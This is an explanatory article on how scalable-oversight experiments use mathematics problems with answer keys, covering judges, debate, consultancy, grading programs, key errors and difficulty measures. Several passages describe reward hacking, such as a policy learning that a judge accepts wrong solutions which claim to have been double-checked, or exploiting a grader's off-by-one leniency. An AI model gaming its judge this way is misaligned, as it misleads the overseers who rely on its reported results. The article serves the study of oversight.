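# Mathematics problems with known answers in experiments on AI oversight

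## Why oversight experiments use mathematics

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer, either a person or a smaller model, accurately supervise a more capable AI system. Researchers often test these methods on mathematics problems with known answers. A strong model writes solutions, a weaker judge decides which are correct, and the researchers use the known answers to count the judge's mistakes.

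These methods are needed because of how developers train language models. A model writes several replies to a request, a person or another model rates them, and training makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. This works as long as the rater can tell good replies from bad. A rater who can't will give a confident wrong proof the same mark as a right one, and further training will push the model towards whatever gets high marks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists sycophancy, bragging and misleading the user among the behaviours that faulty rewards produce. This becomes more of a concern as models become more capable, because raters have more trouble judging work beyond their own ability.

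To find out whether a proposed remedy, such as having the overseer question the model before rating it, helps, researchers have to count how often the overseer's verdicts are right. Nobody can do this on the tasks that motivate the field, because anyone who could would make a better overseer. Researchers therefore choose tasks with known answers, withhold the answers from the overseer, and use them to score the verdicts afterwards.

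### From sandwiching to the answer key

The plan goes back to Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, written at the funder Open Philanthropy. Cotra proposed to "sandwich" a model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at some task and one more capable. The less capable group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model, and the experts supply the standard of comparison. In one of Cotra's examples, people who speak only English or only French train a model to translate between the two languages, aiming for the quality that bilingual trainers achieve. In the discussion under the essay, Cotra endorsed a strict version in which the experts and any data from them stay out of training altogether.

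Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a first test of the idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered multiple-choice questions with the help of a chat model that often made errors. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many subjects, people alone got 57% right, the model at its best 66%, and people with the model 75%. On questions about a long story that participants had only five minutes to consult, the figures were 49%, 67% and 77%.

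The trial is important to the history of mathematics in this field because Bowman and colleagues left the experts out and graded the participants against the answers that came with the questions. They described this as a relaxation of Cotra's design. A list of answers cannot show how well an expert could have made the model perform, but it made some measurements very easy. For example, when the participants' pooled vote on an MMLU question reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues also relaxed the rule of secrecy by showing participants the correct answer after each question, so that they could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. The paper lists this among its limitations, because a real overseer has to decide without such help when a method is reliable enough to use.

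Mathematics problems suit the simplified design better than multiple-choice questions do. A model can write a free-form solution of any length, and a computer can still score it by comparing the last line with the known answer. Thousands of problems with known answers already exist, and scoring another million solutions takes very little computation.

Mathematics is nevertheless an odd choice by Cotra's standard. Cotra wanted work on "fuzzy" tasks, where no simple automatic signal shows whether the model did well, and excluded Go because wins and losses are enough to train a superhuman player. School and competition mathematics hardly qualifies either, since a developer can train directly on the answer key. Experimenters therefore recreate the difficulty artificially. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues use the key to measure what happens in their main training runs but keep it out of the reward,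 reasoning that anyone who had such labels in practice would simply train on them.

### A small invented experiment

An experiment might use 200 problems with an answer key. One problem asks how many positive divisors 360 has. Since 360 = 2³ × 3² × 5, the answer is (3+1)(2+1)(1+1) = 24, but a solver who forgets to add 1 to each exponent gets 6. The model under oversight, called the policy, writes a solution to each problem. A weaker model, called the judge, accepts or rejects each solution without seeing the key. The experimenter then uses the key to sort the results.

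| | Answer matches key | Answer differs from key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts | 126 (true acceptances) | 24 (false acceptances) | 150 |
| Judge rejects | 14 (false rejections) | 36 (true rejections) | 50 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts, 24 out of 60, or 40%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct solutions that it rejects, 14 out of 140, or 10%. Without the answer key, an observer would have only the totals in the right-hand column, 150 acceptances and 50 rejections. A perfect judge would produce the same totals if the policy had solved 150 problems, and a judge that ignored the solutions and accepted three in four at random might too.

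When the judge's verdicts are used as a training reward, false rejections that occur at random mostly slow the policy's learning. False acceptances are more dangerous if they follow a pattern, because the policy can learn the pattern and repeat it. For example, the judge might tend to accept wrong solutions that end with a claim to have double-checked everything. The policy can then earn more reward by exploiting the judge's errors while its work does not improve, which is usually called reward hacking.

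Overall accuracy is a poor summary of such a table. This judge is right on 162 of 200 solutions, or 81%, and a judge that accepted everything would score 70%. Now let the policy improve until it solves 190 of the 200. With unchanged error rates the first judge scores 88.5%, and the judge that accepts everything scores 95%. Partly for this reason Kenton and colleagues (2026) report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which draws on all four cells:

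(true acceptances × true rejections − false acceptances × false rejections) ÷ √(acceptances × rejections × correct solutions × wrong solutions)

For the table above, this is (126 × 36 − 24 × 14) ÷ √(150 × 50 × 140 × 60), or about 0.53. A perfect judge gets 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness gets about 0.

All of this assumes that the answer key is correct and that a solution should be accepted if its final answer is correct, but neither assumption is always true.

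### The problem sets

Oversight experiments often use the same few collections of problems. The easiest is GSM8K, introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). It has 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions in seven subjects. Within each subject, the problems are graded from level 1, the easiest for humans, to level 5, the hardest. Each MATH solution ends with the answer in a box, and a program compares that answer with the key, allowing for different ways of writing the same answer.

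"AIME-style" problems follow the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a three-hour, 15-question exam for strong high-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 (UK Government BEIS, *AIME 2026*), so checking a response against the known answer is trivial. Olympiad sets are harder and more varied. *Omni-MATH* (2024) rates olympiad-level problems on a scale from 0 to 10. Contests such as the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) ask for proofs, which need a grader.

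Most of these sets are no longer hard for the best models. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) calls a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the ceiling that they cannot distinguish between models. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested on MATH in 2021 scored between 3% and 7%, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues note that Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model, has now largely saturated it. GSM8K is easier than MATH, so there is presumably little room for improvement there either. The top score on Vals AI's *AIME* leaderboard was 98% in April 2026, and the company no longer runs the test on new models.

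Models took a little longer to master olympiad problems. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), an account of the evaluation platform MathArena, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. The best model available before the 2025 contest had scored just under 5% on that year's problems. MathArena's Apex set consists of 12 final-answer problems that no model its makers tried in August 2025 could solve. By May 2026 the top score on the set was 80%.

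In oversight experiments, saturation leaves too few wrong solutions to study. A policy that solves 97% of 200 problems leaves only six, too few to estimate a false acceptance rate. Experimenters then have to find harder problems or handicap the policy. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues suspect that saturation led Wells and colleagues to cap their policy's written reasoning at 768 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). For their own experiments, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used a private set of AIME-like problems, about two thirds of which their judge could solve alone.

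### What the judge reads and where the verdict goes

The judge in the invented experiment read only a solution. Other protocols give the judge less or more information. The definitions here follow *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, in which Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) turned each question, including some from GSM8K, into a choice between one correct and one incorrect answer.

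In direct answering, the judge gets the question and the two candidate answers (say, 24 and 6 divisors) and chooses between them without help. This is the baseline that a protocol using a stronger model ought to beat.

In consultancy, a single stronger model argues for one of the answers, and the judge may question it. The experimenter picks that answer in assigned consultancy, while in open consultancy the consultant argues for the answer it would itself give. For assigned consultancy, Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran each question twice, with the consultant arguing once for the correct answer and once for the incorrect one, so a judge who always believes the consultant scores 50%. Under open consultancy, the same judge gets the score the consultant would get alone, which was 84% on the group of tasks that included GSM8K. A high score under open consultancy may therefore be due entirely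 to the consultant's accuracy.

In debate, one model defends 24 and another defends 6, usually over several rounds, and each can attack what the other has written. The judge reads the exchange and decides between them. Irving and colleagues, who proposed debate in 2018, hoped that telling the truth would be the winning strategy when both sides play as well as possible. In a variant that fits free-form mathematics, one model writes a solution and a second criticises it.

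Once the judge has given its verdicts, researchers may just count the errors, as in the table, or train on the verdicts. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), the policy's reward is another model's verdict, so the policy is also trained on the judge's mistakes. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from checking the policy's answer against the answer key, without a judge.

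A reward model is trained to score solutions, and researchers use it either to train a policy or to pick the best of many attempts. Cobbe and colleagues built an early one, called a "verifier", for GSM8K. They had a model write 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each solution by its final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the mark. The verifier then chose among attempts at new problems. Performance rose as the number of attempts grew to 400 and fell after that, probably because a larger pool contains more wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Researchers could detect this decline only by checking the chosen solutions against the answer key, because the verifier's score for the chosen solution cannot fall as the pool grows.

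### Performance gap recovered

To compare methods across experiments, researchers often state how much of the possible improvement a method delivers:

performance gap recovered = (method − weak baseline) ÷ (ceiling − weak baseline)

If a policy solves 60% of new problems when trained on a weak judge's verdicts alone and 80% when trained on the answer key, a new oversight method that brings it to 75% has recovered (75 − 60) ÷ (80 − 60) = 0.75, or 75% of the gap. A method scores 0 if the policy still solves 60%, a negative number if it solves less, and more than 100% if it solves more than 80%.

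The ratio does not show the size of the gap. If the baseline had been 78% and the new method had reached 79.5%, the ratio would again be 75%, but the gain would be only one and a half points. The 45% that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues report for debate training corresponds to about two percentage points of accuracy. The formula also needs a ceiling, which these experiments get by training on the answer key, so the ratio cannot be computed in this way for a task without a key.

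### What mathematics has and other work lacks

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues think oversight is most needed for tasks such as summarizing long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values. A summary can be accurate and still leave out something important, and two competent readers may disagree about whether it did. Such a case would not have fit in the invented table, where each of the 200 solutions went into one of two columns because each problem had a single short answer that everybody accepted before the experiment began.

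Mathematics has features that other work lacks, and they can make an oversight method look better or worse than it is. A judge can count the divisors of 360 for itself and compare results, and the protocol may get credit for what the judge's own check achieved. Such a check hardly exists for a research plan. But if the judge can solve the problem unaided, a debate has little to add, and a protocol that would have been valuable on harder material looks useless. The question for any result obtained with a hidden answer key is therefore whether it depends on these features and, if so, whether they made the method look better or worse.

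## What a matching final answer shows about a solution

Oversight experiments on mathematics usually label solutions by final-answer matching, which counts a solution as correct if and only if its final answer equals the one in the answer key. The label depends on a single line, even though the judge has read the whole solution. A label can mislead because the grading program fails to recognize a right answer, the key is wrong, or the model reached the right answer by an argument that does not support it.

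### How a grading program compares answers

The model puts its final answer in a box, as in the MATH solutions. The program takes the contents of the last box, normalizes them by removing mathematically irrelevant differences, such as spaces or a trailing full stop, and compares the result with the key. For the problem about the divisors of 360, "24", "24.0" and "2³ × 3" should all match the entry 24, but comparing the text alone would match only the first.

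The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes one such procedure. A program extracts the answer that follows the model's reasoning and parses it with Math-Verify, a library for mathematical expressions. If the text is identical to the key, the program accepts the answer. Otherwise, Math-Verify tests whether the two expressions are equivalent. The developers warn that the library can still make mistakes on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers.

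A more lenient grading program rejects fewer right answers but accepts more wrong ones. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) gives examples of both errors. The strictest program in its comparison rejected correct answers because of their boxing or punctuation. OpenAI's o3 model, used as a grader, accepted a correct family of functions written with different letters, but it also gave credit for a set of solutions that was only partly correct.

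### Right answers that the program rejects

On mathematics, rule-based graders err mostly by rejecting right answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such errors, reports that at least 99% of the answers these graders accept are right, but that on average they reject 7% to 14% of right answers. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, one program rejected 10.4% of the right answers and accepted no wrong ones. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct. These had most often been rejected because the answer differed from the key in language, formatting or notation. *TinyV* (2025) lists typical cases, such as a key with "+∞" where the model wrote "∞".

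The share of right answers that the program misses depends heavily on the problems. In *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the same program missed 5% of right answers on MATH and 14% on a newer training set. The share should be much lower on AIME-style problems, because there are few ways to write a short whole number.

False acceptances are rarer but can follow a pattern. The audit of rejected responses also found a grader that accepted any answer off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A policy in training could in principle exploit this rule, but only on problems with large answers.

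### Wrong entries in the key

Errors in the answer key are most common among the hardest problems. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that a review Epoch AI published in June 2026 found errors in 42% of the 350 problems. Epoch AI revised 135 of them and removed 12.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects, also contains errors. *HLE-Verified* (2026) confirmed only 668 of the questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The corrections raised the accuracy of eight models by 7 to 10 percentage points on average. Experts who checked problems from the corrected set for *The Missing Primitive* (2026) found 15 more wrong official answers. Correcting these changed the grades of 11 of the strongest model's answers, all from wrong to right.

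Easier sets have errors too. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in GSM8K had carried over into later benchmarks whose makers had assumed the original labels were correct.

In an oversight experiment, an unnoticed error in the answer key can make a correct judgment count as a mistake, so the oversight method looks worse than it is. This effect grows as the policy improves. Suppose that four of the 200 entries in a key are wrong, all on problems that the policy has solved. If the policy has solved 140 problems, the key marks 64 solutions as wrong, including the four correct ones. A perfect judge accepts those four, so its false acceptance rate appears to be 6%. If the policy has solved 194 problems, the key marks only ten solutions as wrong, and the same judge appears to have a false acceptance rate of 40%.

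Researchers can separate these errors only by checking the disputed cases by hand. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) did this, classifying each apparent failure as a model error, grader error or benchmark error. Benchmark errors included problems that left out an assumption needed to determine the answer.

### Right answers from unsound arguments

Even if the grader and the answer key are free of errors, a match shows only that the model's final answer is correct. The model may have remembered the answer from its training data or guessed it. *Brains vs. Bytes* (Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a problem that asks for all functions f that satisfy f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). A model tries f(x) = kx, finds that it works and gives it as the answer. The answer is right, but nearly all of the difficulty lies in proving that no other functions work.

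Other solutions reach the correct answer through nonsensical reasoning. *Beyond Correctness* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a solution to a puzzle about four coins that should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, one of which is counterfeit. The model begins by weighing the two lightest coins against the two heaviest. Even if all the coins were genuine, the scale would tilt, with 3 grams on one side and 8 on the other, so the tilt reveals almost nothing about which coin is fake. The model makes further deductions from this weighing and arrives at the correct answer, that two weighings are enough.

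In the first half of 2025, several groups measured how often a right answer comes with a wrong solution. *Large Language Models and Mathematical Reasoning Failures* (Boye and Moëll, February 2025) tested eight models on 50 word problems, most of them newly written. Boye graded all 400 responses by hand. Of the 211 right answers, 21 (10%) came with a wrong solution. Another six responses had sound reasoning but a slip at the end that made the final answer wrong.

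*Brains vs. Bytes*, from April, used 455 much harder problems, all shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) between 2009 and 2023. Seven evaluators, all with olympiad medals or doctoral-level training, graded solutions by five models. On the problems that ask for a definite answer, the models found it 31% to 63% of the time. For three of the models, including DeepSeek-R1, none of the solutions that reached the right answer was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini did best, with 14.3% of such solutions fully correct.

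*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, June 2025) reports an audit of solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and another open model, QwQ-32B, to 146 answer-finding problems from the IMO, a preliminary round of the Chinese olympiad and an online collection. Graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning, and different people reviewed each annotation in three rounds. The models got 117 answers right, but only 58 of those solutions (49.6%) were sound. On the IMO problems, the count was 0 out of 13.

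*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) found a smaller gap the same month. Its human judges, mostly former IMO contestants or finalists in national selection, examined solutions with right answers to 112 recent competition problems. When a valid proof was also required, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%, although the two had found similar numbers of right answers.

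The results of these audits differ partly because the audits used different standards of soundness. Guo and colleagues required every step to follow from the earlier ones, while Dekoninck and colleagues told their judges which minor omissions to tolerate. The choice of problems also matters, since a function like f(x) = kx is easier to guess than a large whole number. But o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the same problems and judges, so the models must also differ in how often their arguments support their answers.

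The gap has since shrunk for the best models. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models on 382 competition problems, counting a solution only if the answer was right and a second model, GPT-OSS-120B, found the justification complete. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol passed both checks on 93.4% of the problems. If the checking model made no errors, at most 6.6% of GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions were unsound but had the right answer. The checking model was accurate on 93.5% of a sample of 200 solutions.

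*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, August 2026) audited eleven models on hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, looking for right answers reached by search, guesswork or a recalled formula instead of the derivation the question was meant to test. A panel of AI graders flagged 44% of right answers from the older GPT-4.1, 21% from GPT-5.5 and 11% from Kimi-K3. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest rate, 8.2%, but it was on the panel and did not grade itself, so its solutions were flagged only when both remaining graders agreed.

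However, these rates do not measure how often the reasoning was unsound. In one of the flagged solutions, a model had to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It estimated their size, tested numbers nearby and multiplied candidates until the product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it avoids the intended number theory. But a number has only one factorization into primes, so the check proves the answer is right, and an overseer would have no reason to reject the solution. The panel also agreed with human experts on only 75% of the 120 solutions set aside to test it.

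Difficulty has a clearer effect. The panel flagged 0.5% of solutions to easy mathematics problems, including those from the two lowest levels of MATH, and 38% of solutions to olympiad problems. On easy problems, a matching answer is therefore good evidence of a sound solution.

### How a perfect judge of reasoning would score

The 146 problems from *Right Is Not Enough* show what this does to a measurement of oversight.

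| | Answer matches key | Answer differs from key | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 58 | 0 | 58 |
| Unsound reasoning | 59 | 29 | 88 |
| Total | 117 | 29 | 146 |

A judge that assessed reasoning perfectly would accept the 58 sound solutions and reject the other 88. Its verdicts would match the label on the 58 and on the 29 solutions with wrong answers, which is 87 out of 146, or about 60%. A judge that worked out each answer correctly and compared only the last line would score 100%, and one that accepted every solution without reading it would score 80%.

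Measured against the label, the careful judge has a false acceptance rate of zero and a false rejection rate of 50%, so an experimenter looking only at these rates would conclude that it is far too strict. The Matthews correlation coefficient is more informative here, at about 0.40 for the careful judge and, by convention, 0 for the judge that accepts everything. Still, a protocol that taught a judge to read more carefully could lower its measured accuracy on problems like these.

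How much this matters depends on which model wrote the solutions. Going by the figures of Petrov and colleagues, a perfect judge of the reasoning in GPT-5.6-Sol's solutions would agree with the label at least 93% of the time. Smaller models may reach correct answers through flawed reasoning more often. When Ye and colleagues had Claude examine 2,000 samples from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it found flawed reasoning in 26% of those with correct final answers.

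The same mismatch weakens the answer key as a training reward. Let α be the probability that the policy reasons soundly, and ε the probability that an unsound solution ends in the right answer anyway. If sound reasoning always leads to the right answer, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is

α + ε(1 − α) = (1 − ε)α + ε

Ye and colleagues, who set out this decomposition, assume that ε, the chance of reaching the right answer without sound reasoning, is small. Among the 146 problems, it was 67% (59 of 88 cases). At that rate, sound reasoning would raise the expected reward from 0.67 to 1, which is only a third of the difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer.

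### When finding a flaw is not enough

An experimenter can remove the mismatch by telling the judge to ignore the quality of the argument and rule only on the final answer, as Kenton and colleagues (2026) did in their debate experiments. The judge's ruling and the label then both concern whether the final answer is correct, but the judge's task becomes harder, which Kenton and colleagues list as a limitation of their work.

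Suppose a solution to the divisor problem adds the exponents in the prime factorization of 360 to get 6, multiplies by 4 for no stated reason and gives 24 as the answer. A judge assessing the reasoning can reject the solution at the second step. A judge assessing only the final answer has to count the divisors itself, because a flawed solution can still reach the right answer. That is easy for 360, but on a problem the judge can't solve, it may find a real error in the reasoning and still not know whether the final answer is correct.

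Of the 146 solutions, 80% had the right answer, and among the 88 with unsound reasoning, 67% still did. A judge that rejected all 88 would have been wrong, by the label, about two thirds of the time. A critic in a debate can therefore convince the judge of a genuine error and still leave the judge with good reason to accept the answer.

Debate was supposed to help because checking one disputed step is easier than solving the whole problem. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that having to derive the answer independently removes part of this advantage. In this respect, final-answer matching probably makes debate look less useful than it would be for work such as a safety argument, where a serious flaw is reason enough to send it back.

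### Labels that cover the reasoning

Experimenters who want a label for the whole solution have several options, all of them more expensive than comparing answers.

| Label | What it certifies | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Matching final answer | The last line equals the entry in the key | Almost nothing once the key exists |
| Step labels | The annotator found no false statement before the marked step | A qualified person has to read each step |
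| Expert-graded proof | A competent reader found no serious error or gap | 13 judges and four weeks for the 5,062 proofs of Dekoninck and colleagues |
| Machine-checked proof | The formal proof establishes the formal statement | Little for the check, but over $50 per problem to generate the proof with some systems, according to *Beyond Benchmarks* |

Annotators usually stop labeling steps at the first error. *LSR-Ben* (2026) explains why: once a later step uses a false conclusion, annotators can no longer say definitely whether that step is wrong. Under the rules in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), annotators mark the earliest false statement, even if the model later repairs it, and treat the correctness of the final answer as a separate question. Such rules can give a good solution an error label because of a harmless slip, while a guess may get no error label if everything the model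 wrote was true and only the proof was missing.

Step labels are also noisy. *Checking the Checkers* estimates that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a large dataset that researchers use to train reward models that score individual steps.

Expert grading catches missing proofs, but experts also make mistakes. When two judges graded the same proof for *The Open Proof Corpus*, they agreed 90.4% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. Where graders award points, someone also has to decide how many points a proof needs to count as correct. When *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) counted proofs with 6 points out of 7 as correct, as well as those with full marks, the measured accuracy of most model graders changed.

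A strong model can grade proofs at a much lower cost than humans can. In the tests by Dekoninck and colleagues, GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 89.3% of 292 proofs, close to the rate at which humans agreed with each other. Other models are too generous. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), Llama 4 Maverick gave university-level proofs 90.2%, compared with a human consensus of 67.7%. On the 2026 USAMO, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave Claude Opus 4.6 a score of 66%, which human reviewers reduced to 47%. An experimenter who takes labels from a model is trusting one AI judge to evaluate another. That is defensible when the grader is far stronger than the judge being tested, but the labels are no longer independent of AI judgment, as they were with an answer key.

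Machine-checked proofs avoid this dependence. The model writes its proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program verifies every inference. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, which is why a human expert checked each statement in MathArena's Lean benchmark. Writing such proofs was still difficult for general-purpose models in 2026. In May, GPT-5.5 proved 17% of that benchmark's research-level statements. In September, *ProofGap* (2026) reported that, within eight attempts, GPT-5.6-Sol could fill 87.9% of single gaps in formal proofs but could prove only 21.4% of the complete exercises the gaps came from.

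*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) made proofs easier to write by using a notation small enough to describe in a short prompt. Models often wrote proofs containing errors that they rejected when shown the faulty inference on its own. An automatic checker can locate such errors without a judge, so a solution that comes with a machine-checked proof is a poor test of oversight unless the experimenter hides the proof from the judge and uses it only to label the solution.

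## Hard to solve and hard to check

Even with reliable labels, an experimenter needs problems that are too hard for the judge to solve alone. Experimenters rank problems by difficulty and use the hard ones to represent work beyond the judge's ability. But they measure difficulty in several ways, and a problem can be hard by one measure and easy by another.

Some measures of difficulty use human ratings, such as the five levels of MATH or the school grade a question is meant for. Others count the words in the question or the steps in the solution. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) used six measures of these kinds and one based on models. A common model-based measure is the failure rate, the share of models' attempts that end in a wrong answer. Researchers can also measure how often a checker misjudges solutions to a problem.

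Only the difficulty of checking describes the overseer's task. It depends on the solution and the checker as well as on the problem. For example, a solution that counts the divisors of 360 by listing them in pairs (1 × 360, 2 × 180 and so on) is easier to check than one that gives only the answer, 24. The other measures are convenient because researchers can compute them before any judge sees a solution, but they are useful here only if they predict the judge's errors.

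### The Rasch model

A failure rate depends on which models attempted the problem. Educational testers have the same difficulty with students, and they deal with it through item response theory, which estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, puts both on one scale:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

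A test taker whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. One more unit of ability raises the chance to 73%, and two more raise it to 88%.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RIDE*, fitted the model to the answers of 35 language models to 2,000 mathematics problems. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. One problem, about the area of a triangle, received a difficulty of 0.778. The formula then gives these chances of solving it:

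| Model | Share of the 2,000 problems solved | Ability | Chance on the triangle problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 13% | −3.427 | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 64% | −0.135 | 29% |
| QwQ-32B | 95% | 2.813 | 88% |

For GPT-4o, the calculation is 1 / (1 + exp(0.135 + 0.778)) = 0.29.

The common scale is most useful when different models have attempted different problems. If every model has attempted every problem, the Rasch model ranks the problems in the same order as their failure rates, because the estimate for a problem depends only on how many models solved it. Li, Xu and colleagues appear to overlook this. They gave difficulties of 0.599 and 0.778 to two problems, each solved by 13 of the 35 models, and attribute the gap to four strong models that solved only the first. The gap more likely comes from the 400 simulated test takers they added to the data.

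### Hard for people, hard for models

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, compared Rasch difficulty with human measures on a much larger scale. They collected results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models, for six sets of questions: GSM8K, MATH, ARC (school science), MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), BBH (varied reasoning tasks) and MuSR (puzzles set in long stories). Between 4,354 and 5,870 models had answered each set.

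The rankings barely changed when Kordi and colleagues refitted the model using only a random quarter of the language models. The new and old rankings had a rank correlation of at least 0.998, where 1 means the problems are in the same order and about 0 means the orders are unrelated. Two newer language models that weren't used in the fit also did worse on the problems ranked as harder.

Human measures of difficulty correlated weakly and inconsistently with these rankings. On MATH, the correlation was 0.56 for answer length but −0.08 for the number of reasoning steps. On GSM8K, the correlation for the number of steps was 0.49. On MMLU-Pro, questions with longer answers were if anything easier for the models, with a correlation of −0.28.

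The MATH result comes from a leaderboard that used only problems from Level 5, the hardest, so it cannot show whether models and people agree about the five levels. Step counts might predict difficulty better across the whole range. But two other comparisons also found only modest agreement. For their 2,000 problems, Li, Xu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.34 between Rasch difficulty and ratings on a scale meant for human contestants. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found a correlation of 0.39 on 1,385 mathematics questions from the SAT, the US college admission test. The difficulty labels for those questions come from trials with students.

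When SAT questions differed sharply in difficulty for students and models, they were usually hard for students and easy for models. Of the questions in the hardest third for students, 32% were solved by over 90% of the 21 models. Of those in the easiest third, only 1.3% were too hard for most of the models. An experimenter who picks problems because people find them hard may therefore give a model judge many problems that it can easily solve.

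Asking the judge which problems are too hard for it does not help much either. Li, Chen and colleagues had each model rate the difficulty of questions with the correct answers in view, and separately had it solve them. When a question the model got wrong was compared with one it got right, the model had rated the missed question as harder about 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

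Model-based difficulty ratings are also unreliable when the answer key is wrong, because models that solve the problem are marked as failing and it looks very hard. When Kordi and colleagues reviewed the hardest tenth of GSM8K, they found five such errors, just under 4% of the problems in that group. Five errors are too few to distort the ranking much, but answer keys for more advanced problems contain many more.

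### Training on one level of difficulty

Overseers can label easy problems more reliably than hard ones, so it matters whether training on easy problems improves a model's work on hard ones. Kordi and colleagues tested this by sorting the problems in each set by Rasch difficulty and dividing them into ten equal bins. They trained a model on the solutions from one bin, then compared its accuracy on the other nine before and after training. They repeated this for every bin with seven Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

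The gains shrank with distance from the training bin. After training on the easiest tenth of MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B did well on other easy questions but much less well in the harder half. Training on the hardest BBH questions made it worse at the easy ones than before training. GSM8K was a partial exception, since training on one bin helped the Qwen2.5 models on many others, but the Llama models showed little of this transfer. On ARC, training had almost no effect in any bin.

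The evidence from mathematics is weaker than that from MMLU-Pro, partly because each bin of MATH or GSM8K held only about 130 problems, compared with 1,200 for MMLU-Pro. On MATH, training on the official solutions made every model worse, so Kordi and colleagues replaced them with correct solutions written by models. They also cut off responses after 256 tokens during testing. That is short for a Level 5 problem, so some of the measured changes may reflect the length of a model's responses.

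Hase and colleagues, who relied mainly on human measures of difficulty, found much better transfer from easy problems to hard ones. Kordi and colleagues suggest that this is partly because human measures separate the problems poorly. If a set that is easy for people contains many problems that are hard for models, training on it already includes training on hard problems.

### When checking is easier than solving

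Problems that models usually fail to solve can still have solutions that are easy to check. Finding the prime factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking the answer 83 × 97 takes one multiplication. If a number has several hundred digits, even a large computer may be unable to find its factors, but multiplying them to check an answer still takes a fraction of a second.

Indefinite integrals are similar, because differentiating a proposed answer shows whether it is right. In *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), one model wrote integrals for another to solve. By the third round, 8.7% of the proposed problems were valid and the solver failed every attempt at them. These problems have the highest possible failure rate, but a program can still check any answer to them.

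Other solutions are easy to follow but hard to check. Suppose a solver tries to prove that n³ + n + 3 is never divisible by 7. The solver works through the cases where n leaves a remainder of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 or 6 on division by 7, and correctly shows that the expression is not divisible by 7 in any of them. But the solver has left out remainder 5, and n = 5 gives 133 = 7 × 19. A checker who only looks for false statements in the six cases will find none. The gap is easy to notice when there are only seven cases, but in a long proof the checker may have to work out independently what the full list of cases should be.

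Models make this mistake on real problems. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a solution by Claude Sonnet 4 to a problem from the 2024 IMO shortlist. The proof had to cover every number that is not an even integer, but it covered only some of them. Human annotators spotted a missing case, while Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open model, accepted the step. Model graders in *QEDBENCH* were similarly too lenient on proofs that failed to state that a graph was connected, which the argument required. Human graders gave these proofs only half marks.

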